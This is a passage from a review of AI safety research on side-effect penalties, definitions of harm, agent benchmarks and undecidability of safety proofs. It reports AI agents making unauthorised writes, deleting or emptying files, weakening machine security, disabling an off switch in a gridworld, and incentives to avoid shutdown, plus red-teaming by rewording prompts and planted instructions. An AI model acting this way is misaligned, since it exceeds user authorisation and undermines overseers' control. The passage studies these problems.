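Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, and scaled performance so that the desired behaviour scored 1 and the unwanted behaviour scored 0. Badly designed penalties did worse than no penalty. On the sushi board, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while one with a relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline scored 0. On the vase board, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while one with a discounted relative reachability penalty and an inaction baseline scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility both did well on all the boards when combined with the stepwise baseline.

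Turner and colleagues tested agents on five boards. A standard agent failed on three and one using relative reachability failed on two, while the full version of attainable utility preservation got the best outcome on all five. One board had an off switch that would end the episode unless the agent disabled it. Penalizing only lost options did not stop the agent from disabling the switch, because an agent has more options if it stays on. This is partly why they penalize any change in attainable utility, including gains.

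These boards have a few dozen states, and the agents that performed best had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, SafeLife, which has billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. Agents earn points by creating or removing patterns, and the test measures how much they disturb green patterns that don't affect their reward.

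Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat on a pattern-building task in a quiet environment, where a penalty weight of 1 cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum and lowered performance from 0.48 to 0.42. It did much worse on a pattern-removal task in which some cells kept producing new yellow ones at random. A weight of 0.5 reduced disturbance of the green patterns only from 0.28 to 0.23, but raised disturbance of the yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91, because agents destroyed new growth to restore the original board. At a weight of 1.5, agents completed 1% of the task.

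Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020) had more success in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On four tasks, their agent caused 28%, about 75%, 63% and 39% as many side effects as an agent trained without a penalty. It earned less reward than that agent on only one task, and it earned 11% more on the task with random growth. These are good results for a method that contains no information about green cells. But Turner and colleagues tested most agents on the same levels they had trained on, and when they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. A reduction to 39% is also far from "never", and it gives no bound on side effects in levels the agent has not seen.

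### Future tasks and the open door

Why should anyone care whether a vase survives if the task does not need it? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want something else from the same environment later, such as flowers in the vase. Their agent receives an extra reward in proportion to

Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s. This turns the vague question of what counts as a side effect into the somewhat clearer one of what people might ask for next.

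By itself, the extra reward would again lead the agent to take the diner's sushi, since a later task might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the baseline policy from the start. In a predictable world, the agent gets credit only for the smaller of the two values, Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′). Taking the sushi then earns it nothing, because the imaginary agent has no sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in predictable worlds no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline policy, which rules out interference. The agent ends up with the same incentives as under relative reachability.

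This method uses inaction from the start as its baseline because the stepwise version fails in some cases. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the front door stays open. The stepwise version penalizes the agent for the future damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, however, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it.

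People want an agent to close the door but not to put the vase back on the belt, and neither inaction baseline distinguishes between these two ways of undoing an effect. Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reply in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest mapping causes and effects, so that the agent may undo the steps it took towards a goal but not the consequences of reaching it. This requires a causal map of the environment and a task with a clear end, so it doesn't suit an ongoing task such as running a grid.

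### When the task itself is a large change

For a vase in a room, designers can usually find a weight β on impact that works. Whether they can for a national grid depends on two limits on β. Suppose a careful plan earns a reward G and has a measured impact I, while a shortcut earns g more but does damage that adds D to the impact. The agent prefers the careful plan to doing nothing only if β is less than G/I, and to the shortcut only if β is greater than g/D.

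Suppose an office agent can earn 100 points with an impact of 50, and a shortcut adds 2 points and 10 to the impact. Any weight β between 0.2 and 2 makes the agent do the task without the shortcut. If rebuilding the national grid also earns 100 points but has an impact of 1,000, the agent does nothing unless β is below 0.1 and takes the same shortcut unless β is above 0.2, so no weight works. Scaling up the reward along with the impact would help only if the shortcut's gain stayed small. If the rebuild earned 2,000 points, a shortcut that added 1%, or 20 points, for the same damage would again leave no workable weight. In general, a weight exists only if the damage is a larger share of the intended impact than the gain is of the intended reward. On a large problem, terrible damage can be a very small share of the total change.

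Even where a good weight exists, finding it may be dangerous. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it gradually until the AI does something useful. They warn that designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI still does nothing, then skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one on the next step.

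*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to adjust the weight automatically for agents built on language models. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. After every step, the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed loss, α is the tolerated average loss and η is the step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls gradually otherwise. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, an agent without the penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the agent earned about as much reward as it did without the penalty. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell by about a quarter.

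This comes with a real bound. If λ* is the weight at which the agent always takes the default action and λ₀ is the starting weight, the average loss over the first T steps is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that someone observes each loss and that the default action is always harmless. But Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and the formula shows why. Suppose a grid operator tolerates one blackout in 10,000 years. If the weight starts at λ*, the bound still allows a blackout in the first year. The operator could start it one step size higher to exclude that, but the weight would then take 10,000 years to come down to λ*, and until then the agent would do nothing.

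*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks objectives instead of tuning one weight. Low impact comes fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but ahead of the task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh a breach of a higher-ranked objective. This removes the shortcut, but an agent that puts low impact ahead of its task has no reason to start rebuilding a grid.

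### Allowing only the effect people chose

Armstrong and Levinstein respond to this dilemma by exempting the wanted effect from the penalty while keeping it on all other effects. People often know what large effect they want, even though they cannot list the ones they don't want.

The simplest version exempts the AI's message from the penalty, so the AI may write any plan but is penalized for any other influence it has on the world. This would discourage the grid agent from seizing computers to improve its plan. It would do nothing to make the plan safe, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge, and on a grid most of the danger comes from the plan.

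In a second version, people announce in advance how they will recognize success, and the AI compares a world where it is present and the task succeeds with one where the task succeeds by luck without it. The paper's example is an AI that recommends one stock out of a thousand, where a random choice has a one in a thousand chance of being the best. The comparison makes sense only if luck had a reasonable chance of success, so it doesn't suit a task like rebuilding a national grid, which a random sequence of switching operations is unlikely to achieve.

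Their most inventive proposal uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its choices only by what would happen if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so a correct coordinate has almost no impact and the AI can give it. In fact both are on, and the laser hits. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. Two agents on the same power grid would detect each other through the current in the lines.

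### Doing nothing, chaos and value

Some of Lindner and colleagues' objections apply even to small tasks. The baseline should be safe, but for a system in continuous control, doing nothing can be disastrous. If a driver does nothing, the car soon crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that if the baseline is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, if the grid would black out without its controller, a blackout caused by the controller may not count as a deviation. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a safe default policy, which for a grid might be the operators' existing procedures. Experts cannot always design such a policy, and the grid's default would be only as safe as those procedures.

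Chaotic environments cause a different problem. If any action changes next month's weather, every action deviates enormously from the baseline, and the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing probabilities instead of single outcomes. By this measure, an agent that causes one storm instead of another has little impact if storms remain as likely as before. They would describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai, and penalize the AI if switching it on shifts the probabilities. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working implementation.

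They also object that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Suppose, for example, that an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty does not help, because the measure treats both kinds of waste alike. Designers could build their values into the auxiliary goals, but then they would be back to the original difficulty of specifying what matters. *Low impact agency (2023)*, a review of the field, found that researchers still had trouble even defining low impact.

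Lindner and colleagues also propose a more modest use of these measures, in which a high penalty signals that a person should review the plan. This avoids having to either block a large task or allow it without review. On a national grid, however, nearly every important step would raise the signal, so the operator would still have to do much of the checking that the agent was supposed to save. A small change could also go unflagged. An agent that raised the voltage by a few kilovolts might barely alter any of the quantities in the measure, yet leave the grid closer to the point at which generators disconnect.

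## What counts as harm, and how often agents cause it while completing a task

Impact penalties measure how much an agent changes its environment, but not whether those changes leave anyone worse off. A definition of harm has to compare how someone fares with how they would fare in some alternative, and most of the disagreement is about which alternative to use.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

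Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. About 200 of 1,000 patients die under either treatment, but Treatment 2 kills about 100 who would have survived without it, while Treatment 1 kills no one.

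| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Die | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | – | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | – | 0 | 100 |

Treatment 1 has no effect on 400 patients, and the disease kills 200 of them. Treatment 2 itself kills 200 patients, half of whom would have recovered on their own, assuming it is as likely to kill them as anyone else. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, but an algorithm that compares only survival rates would rate the two equally.

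For an action a that led to outcome y, Richens and colleagues define the harm as

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)).

Here ā is a default action, such as giving no treatment, and U is the person's utility. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have followed the default, weighting each by its probability given what actually happened. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated, which is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Benefit is the same sum with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. The gain is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for Treatment 2, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

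To break the tie, Richens and colleagues have the agent maximise U − λh, where λ sets how averse it is to harm. The agent then accepts extra harm only if the benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large, and it prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero.

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so h has to come from a model of how the treatment works. A trial would show only that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. Those figures are compatible with any h from 0 to 0.2, since the 200 patients who die after treatment might all have died without it or might all have lived. The data therefore give only a loose upper limit on harm, and tightening it takes assumptions about causes.

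Avoiding harm is different from being cautious. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and if it is risk-averse enough it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

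Reducing harm can also require only a small loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their measure to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. In the model, a dose slightly lower than the one with the largest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%.

### What an agent cannot learn from outcomes alone

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Anyone with good records can compute such an objective, and the rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning are factual. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action would be at least as good for the user on average and do less harm.

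Their central theorem is that no factual objective is safe in every environment. For any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent maximising the objective will cause needless harm, even if it retrains on data from the changed environment. The theorem needs only a mild assumption, roughly that the user's welfare depends on outcomes and not just on which action the agent picks.

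For example, designers who know that Treatment 2 kills some patients could subtract points for every death that follows it, and the agent would choose Treatment 1. If the disease then changed so that the treatments swapped effects, Treatment 1 would kill 20% of patients and Treatment 2 would sometimes do nothing. Survival would stay at 80% for both, so the new records would look exactly like the old ones. The agent would keep choosing Treatment 1, and out of every 1,000 patients it treated, 100 who would have lived would be killed by the treatment.

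The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a change, and designers who noticed it could revise the penalty. But the theorem rules out any proof that a factual objective will avoid needless harm in every environment, and assuring that a system never causes harm would require that kind of proof. Maximising U − λh with any positive λ does guarantee that the agent avoids needless harm, but only if the agent has a correct causal model, including after the environment changes. Most of the difficulty is then in getting the model right. The guarantee also covers only needless harm, so an agent with any finite λ will still harm someone if the benefit is large enough.

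### A causal definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm through causes. They replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of welfare a person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for that person than d.
- Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

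The definition of harm depends heavily on what "caused" means. The simplest test is whether changing the action would change the outcome. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's more flexible test, which lets an analyst hold some other facts at their actual values while changing the action. They also define strict harm, which adds the requirement that the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

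The account by Beckers and colleagues determines whether harm occurred, whereas Richens and colleagues compute how much. Even determining whether harm occurred can be infeasible in large causal models. Beckers and colleagues expect the models people need in practice to be small, which is plausible for a car crash but much less so for a national power grid.

### Hard cases

**Failing to help.** Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so if harm means leaving someone worse off than they could have been, Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by making "no gift" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues by setting the default level of welfare, d, at Robin's welfare without the clubs. Under both approaches, keeping the clubs would count as harm if Robin had a claim to them.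 Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. The diner harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in parts of Europe where waiters don't expect one. By the same reasoning, a grid agent that leaves a village with its old, wasteful wiring harms nobody unless the operator had promised the village an upgrade.

**Harm that would have happened anyway.** In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming connonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so comparing what happens to him with and without the heart attack shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* handles a similar case, in which one thief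 robs a man just before another would have. It counts only the direct effect of the first robbery and ignores its effect on the second thief. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count gives analysts a great deal of freedom to get the verdict they want.

Either method fixes a flaw in the impact measures, which may not count a blackout that the controller causes if the grid would have failed without the controller.

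**A lesser harm in place of a greater one.** A self-driving car carrying Bob will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and he would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. On the causal account, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that he would have swerved clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, then the car did strictly harm him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They say the definition is valuable because it shows exactly where the two sides differ.

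Richens and colleagues argue that no single formula fits all such cases. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from a man before a second thief can steal $2 from him. In another, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to see harm only in the theft. *Counterfactual harm* concludes that direct harm and total harm are different quantities, and that anyone asking about harm has to choose one. This distinction is reasonable as philosophy but awkward for assurance, because an operator who wants to report "no harm" could choose whichever quantity is zero.

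In one example, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula gives a harm of zero, because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default here is no treatment. The same problem would arise for a grid agent if its default were the operators' existing procedures. It could not count as causing harm as long as it followed them, even if doing so blacked out a town.

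**Harm to a few for the benefit of many.** Suppose a grid agent can reroute power, saving 2,000 households €1 each but costing one clinic €1,500. If U is the total for everyone, the plan raises U by €500 and the harm is zero. If the agent instead calculates harm for each person and adds up the results, the benefit is 2,000 and the harm is 1,500. A harm-averse agent then goes ahead only if 2,000 is more than (1 + λ) × 1,500, so λ must be below one third. On the causal account, the plan harms the clinic if the clinic could expect its bills to stay the same, but this does not determine whether the agent should go ahead.

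A rule never to harm anyone amounts to setting λ to infinity. On a national grid, this would block nearly every plan, because almost any change leaves somebody slightly worse off than the default. An operator who asks for a system that never causes harm must therefore mean a particular kind of harm, one so severe that no saving would justify it.

### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of states as harmful or harmless. Its entropy H(O) is the amount of information, in bits, that someone needs on average to learn whether a state is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) is how much of this a system's specification I supplies. Young's theorem is that

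I(O; I) < H(O),

so some of the truth about harm is always missing. The proof is short. The truth about harm lies outside the system, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would lack nothing, which is a contradiction.

The proof fails at its first step, which assumes the conclusion. A system can contain a complete copy of something that exists outside it. For example, the 435-kilovolt limit on the Spanish network exists independently of any agent, and a designer can copy it into a specification without losing anything. Without that first step, the proof establishes only that I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which holds for any two quantities and allows a perfect match.

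Young makes a better argument with a triage example. A hospital system told to minimise harm can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. People who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about which choice does less harm, so no specification can match all their judgements. The disputes over default actions and default utilities are further evidence of this problem. A complete specification of harm is therefore very unlikely in practice, because people disagree and not because a law of information rules it out.

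Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, but it would be a poor guide to severe harm. Suppose half of all plans do some minor harm and, independently, one in 10,000 causes a disaster. It takes 1 bit to settle whether a plan does minor harm, but only about 0.0015 bits to settle whether it causes a disaster, because the answer is almost always no. A specification that caught every minor harm and missed every disaster would therefore score 99.85%.

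For severe harms, a partial specification may be enough. Few people would dispute that a nationwide blackout is harmful, and laws that set thresholds for catastrophe depend on this kind of agreement. The specification also need not be exact, provided that it errs on the safe side. A rule that kept the Spanish network below 420 kilovolts would forbid many harmless settings, but it would be adequate if it also forbade every setting at which generators disconnect. The agent would save less energy under such a rule.

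It is still hard to link the outcome to the actions that lead to it. A blackout is easy to recognise, but nobody has a list of all the sequences of commands that end in one. For example, a rule about the permitted voltage range would not have stopped the measures that raised the voltage before the Iberian blackout. Young concludes that designers should build systems that act cautiously in situations the specification doesn't cover, and this advice is sound even without the theorem.

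### Counting what nobody authorised

A test needs something that a program can check, and it is easier to check whether an action was permitted than how it affected people's welfare. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the risk on harmless requests as one of authorisation rather than ability, because an agent can finish its task and still do damage by taking sensible-looking steps that the user never approved.

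*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks. Each task gives an agent a request and access to an inbox, a calendar and a system of support tickets. Each task also has a list of changes the user has authorised, which the agent does not see. After the run, a program compares every write, meaning every successful change to the data or message sent, with this list. Any write that is not on the list counts as "collateral damage", apart from trivial bookkeeping such as marking an email as read. The program checks separately whether the agent met the goal.

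In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to an internal ticket about the same fault. These models would still get full marks on a test that measured only task success.

Across 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised write. Agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised write. The 12.8% figure overstates how often agents make unauthorised writes while completing a task, because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The right response is to ask the user which one they meant, so these tasks have no goal to check, and the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the 156 clear tasks, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%) included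 an unauthorised write.

Collateral damage occurred in 21% to 22% of tasks with linked records, such as a series of meetings, an email thread, or a ticket and an email about the same incident, compared with 9% to 11% of other tasks. When split by type of request, however, the paper's rates do not support the conclusion that linked records lead agents to spread changes from one to the next.

| Share of runs with an unauthorised write | Ambiguous requests | Clear requests |
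|---|---|---|
| Linked records | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Other records | 13.6% | 9.1% |

Links between records made no real difference when requests were clear. The whole gap comes from ambiguous requests, where agents faced with several related records usually picked one, although they were instructed to ask. Each cell is based on only a few task templates, so the exact numbers are uncertain. If the pattern holds on larger problems, it matters a good deal, because a short instruction such as "cut losses across the national grid" is ambiguous and nearly everything on a grid is linked.

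On a subset of 115 tasks, instructing GPT-5.4 to stop and ask before risky writes cut its rate of collateral damage from 18.3% to 5.2%, but its goal rate also fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of collateral damage in the main test, at 5.5%, but it also asked the most unnecessary questions, and answering questions reduces the work people save by delegating a task.

Caution does not explain all the differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. These rates are better evidence that similarly successful models can differ in how often they make unauthorised writes than of how current systems behave, because all 11 models were older than the best available when the paper appeared in October 2026.

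### Unauthorised is not the same as harmful

SABENCH does not measure severity. An unrequested comment on an internal ticket and a confidential email to the wrong customer each count as one violation. About half of the runs with collateral damage involved a write that people outside the workspace could see. That figure is closer to a measure of harm, but it still doesn't capture consequences. SABENCH also would not count harm caused by an authorised write, such as sending out a wrong price at the user's request.

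People can disagree even about where the line between authorised and unauthorised falls. Three people judged 106 writes without knowing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and no clear majority on the other 28. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of the 78, and thought the other six were acceptable although the program had flagged them.

Studies of coding agents have the same limitation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases while appearing to finish the job. They also left unrequested scripts behind in up to 79% of runs on system tasks, though these are usually just clutter. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) separates deleting the wrong thing from acting on the right thing with a command that is broader or more destructive than the task requires. This distinction helps engineers find a remedy,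 but neither paper's counts measure harm.

### Looking for harm directly

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (February 2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues searched for harmful behavior in agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. They had a language model slightly reword the instructions for ordinary tasks, up to ten times, until the agent did something harmful. The requests had to stay realistic and innocent. In one case, a user asked for a restricted account, and the agent weakened the login security of the whole machine.

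To minimize disputes about what counts as harm, Jones and colleagues counted only clear damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. This is a partial specification of harm. They also excluded simple mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", although these may matter just as much to a user who loses a file. They reasoned that better models will make fewer such mistakes.

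When GPT-5 did the rewording, the search succeeded with Claude 4.5 Haiku for 61% to 73% of starting points, depending on the type of task. About one starting point in ten led to harm that an automatic judge rated high or critical. People reviewed a sample of the cases the judge had flagged and confirmed 79.5%.

Jones and colleagues kept only tasks on which the agents had done no harm in five runs with the original wording, so that any later harm could be attributed to the rewording. But five harmless runs are weak evidence that an agent is safe with the original wording. An agent that does harm in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of passing that check, and then a 40% chance of doing harm at least once in ten further attempts. Repeated attempts probably account for some of the harm seen after the rewording, though the rates are high enough that the wording very likely mattered too.

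Their explanation is that users cannot list every constraint, and that trying to would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language. Agents therefore have to fill the gaps, and they did not reliably follow safe habits such as preserving data and keeping changes narrow. When given vague requests to clean up, for example, agents deleted more than they should have.

### A harm test beside the task test

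*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge with a program. In its main illustration, a user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another, renumbers the lines, and still works properly when run again. To prevent the script from adding the same lines twice, the agent empties the source file, which the user never asked it to touch. The task test passes because the merged file is correct. A second test, which checks whether the source file is intact, detects the harm.

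A test like this can be simple because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system. Nothing else in the sandbox changes the file, so its starting state is also the state it would have had if the agent had left it alone. Evaluators can therefore compare the outcome with the action to the outcome without it, which a doctor can never do. On a live power grid, demand and weather change by the minute, so the starting state would be the wrong comparison.

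Chen and colleagues tested four agents on 150 tasks. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the designated harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of completion without that harm, at 44.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 26.7%. In 58.2% of cases, the agent completed the task but also caused the harm. More than half of the tasks involved deleting or emptying files, and about a quarter involved making access permissions too loose.

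Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused harm, so these rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. They began with 200 shell-scripting tasks and had a model reword each one and write a matching harm test. They kept a reworded task only if the weaker agent completed it and caused the harm, and they allowed up to five attempts at rewording. This produced 1,046 candidates, and they used further judgements by models to pick the best 150. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests were like these tasks, and agents caused harm on 58% of them, the rate in ordinary use would be about 0.06%. Nobody has measured how common such requests are.

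The design does show that an agent can complete a task while harming the user, and that traps found with weaker agents still work on stronger ones. Because the tests are fixed, developers can also compare two agents, or the same agent before and after a safety measure, without paying for people or models to read every run.

Some of the tests are questionable. Three people reviewed 25 of the 150 tasks, and a majority found 21 of them valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the test detected it correctly. If 16% of all the tasks are invalid, as in this sample, and every agent failed every one of them, agents would still have caused harm on valid tasks in about 42% of cases. The tests can also miss harm, because each one checks for a single harm in the final state of the sandbox. It would not detect other damage, or a permission that the agent loosened and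 later restored. Like SABENCH, the tests give no weight to severity.

Estimating how often agents cause harm in ordinary use would require tasks that were not chosen for their traps, in surroundings like those of real work. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested the effect of surroundings by giving 16 models the same tasks with and without four hazards: a message from someone else who wants the task changed, an instruction planted in a record, a request that involves an app the task does not need, and an action that fails without showing whether it took effect. With all four present, the average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

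Because each task has a version without hazards, the difference between the two versions measures how much the hazards reduce an agent's success. It is not a rate of harm, since an agent can also fail by leaving work undone. Lia and Dipta planted the hazards on purpose, so how often they occur in real work is still unknown. But a shared inbox or a busy control room does contain messages from other people and commands that fail without explanation, so an agent's record in a test environment without such hazards probably overstates how well it would do there.

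## Whether "never" can be proved: the undecidability arguments

A test environment, however realistic, can only show how often an agent does harm in it. An operator who wants assurance that the grid agent will never cause a blackout needs a proof. Several papers argue from computer science that such proofs are impossible, and most of them start from a 1930s result about what one program can determine about another.

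### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a number below zero. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and any input and correctly determines, in finite time, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936, in a slightly different form, that no such checker can exist.

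The proof assumes that a checker, D, exists and derives a contradiction. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take the text of another as its input. With D, a programmer could write a short program G that takes the text of a program p and uses D to predict whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. G loops forever if D predicts that p would stop, and stops if D predicts that p would run forever. When G receives its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

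If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm that by running it until it does. But no amount of waiting can confirm that a program runs forever, and no other method can confirm it for every program that does.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no checker can decide such a property for every program, for example whether the program ever gives the answer 7. A checker can easily decide whether a program is under 100 lines long, because that is a fact about its text.

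### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that reached a journal in 2021, turn the question of harm into a halting question. They suppose that there is some procedure, HarmHumans(), that certainly harms people. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things in order:

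1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. It runs HarmHumans().

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T stops. If someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program harms people, they could run it on HaltHarm to learn whether T stops. No method can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist. The proof holds for any definition of harm that at least one action meets, so settling the disputes about baselines and default actions would not change the result.

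This result concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program on any input, and their conclusion about containment depends on that assumption.

Short, readable programs can raise the same difficulty as HaltHarm, which may look contrived. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unresolved, is that no such number exists. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test. But certifying that it never opens the safe would require proving the conjecture.

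### One exploit against every possible case

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why danger is so much easier to show than safety. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken a given rule. Anyone can check this for particular values by running P for s steps. The two claims people care about are then

P is unsafe: for some x and some s, Viol(P, x, s).

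P is safe: for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call the claim that some input makes a program break a rule Σ₁, and the claim that no input does Π₁. A single exploit proves the first claim. Each passed test settles one case with certainty, but a finite list of tests leaves infinitely many cases unsettled. Kang and Kim therefore say that safety is assured only when it has been proved. This is stricter than ordinary usage, since passed tests can justify some confidence, depending on how many there are and how people chose them.

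Kang and Kim prove that no AI model, however good, could close the gap by guessing where the flaws are. In their set-up, a statistical guesser proposes inputs one at a time, and a checker runs the program on each one. The search ends with "unsafe" if an input breaks the rule, or with "none found" when a preset budget runs out. An "unsafe" result is always correct, but however good the guesser and however large the budget, the search ends with "none found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

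The search must fail on infinitely many unsafe programs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table, correct the answers, and obtain a perfect safety checker, which cannot exist. The argument applies however the guesser works, whether it is a model trained on every known exploit or a program that tries inputs in alphabetical order.

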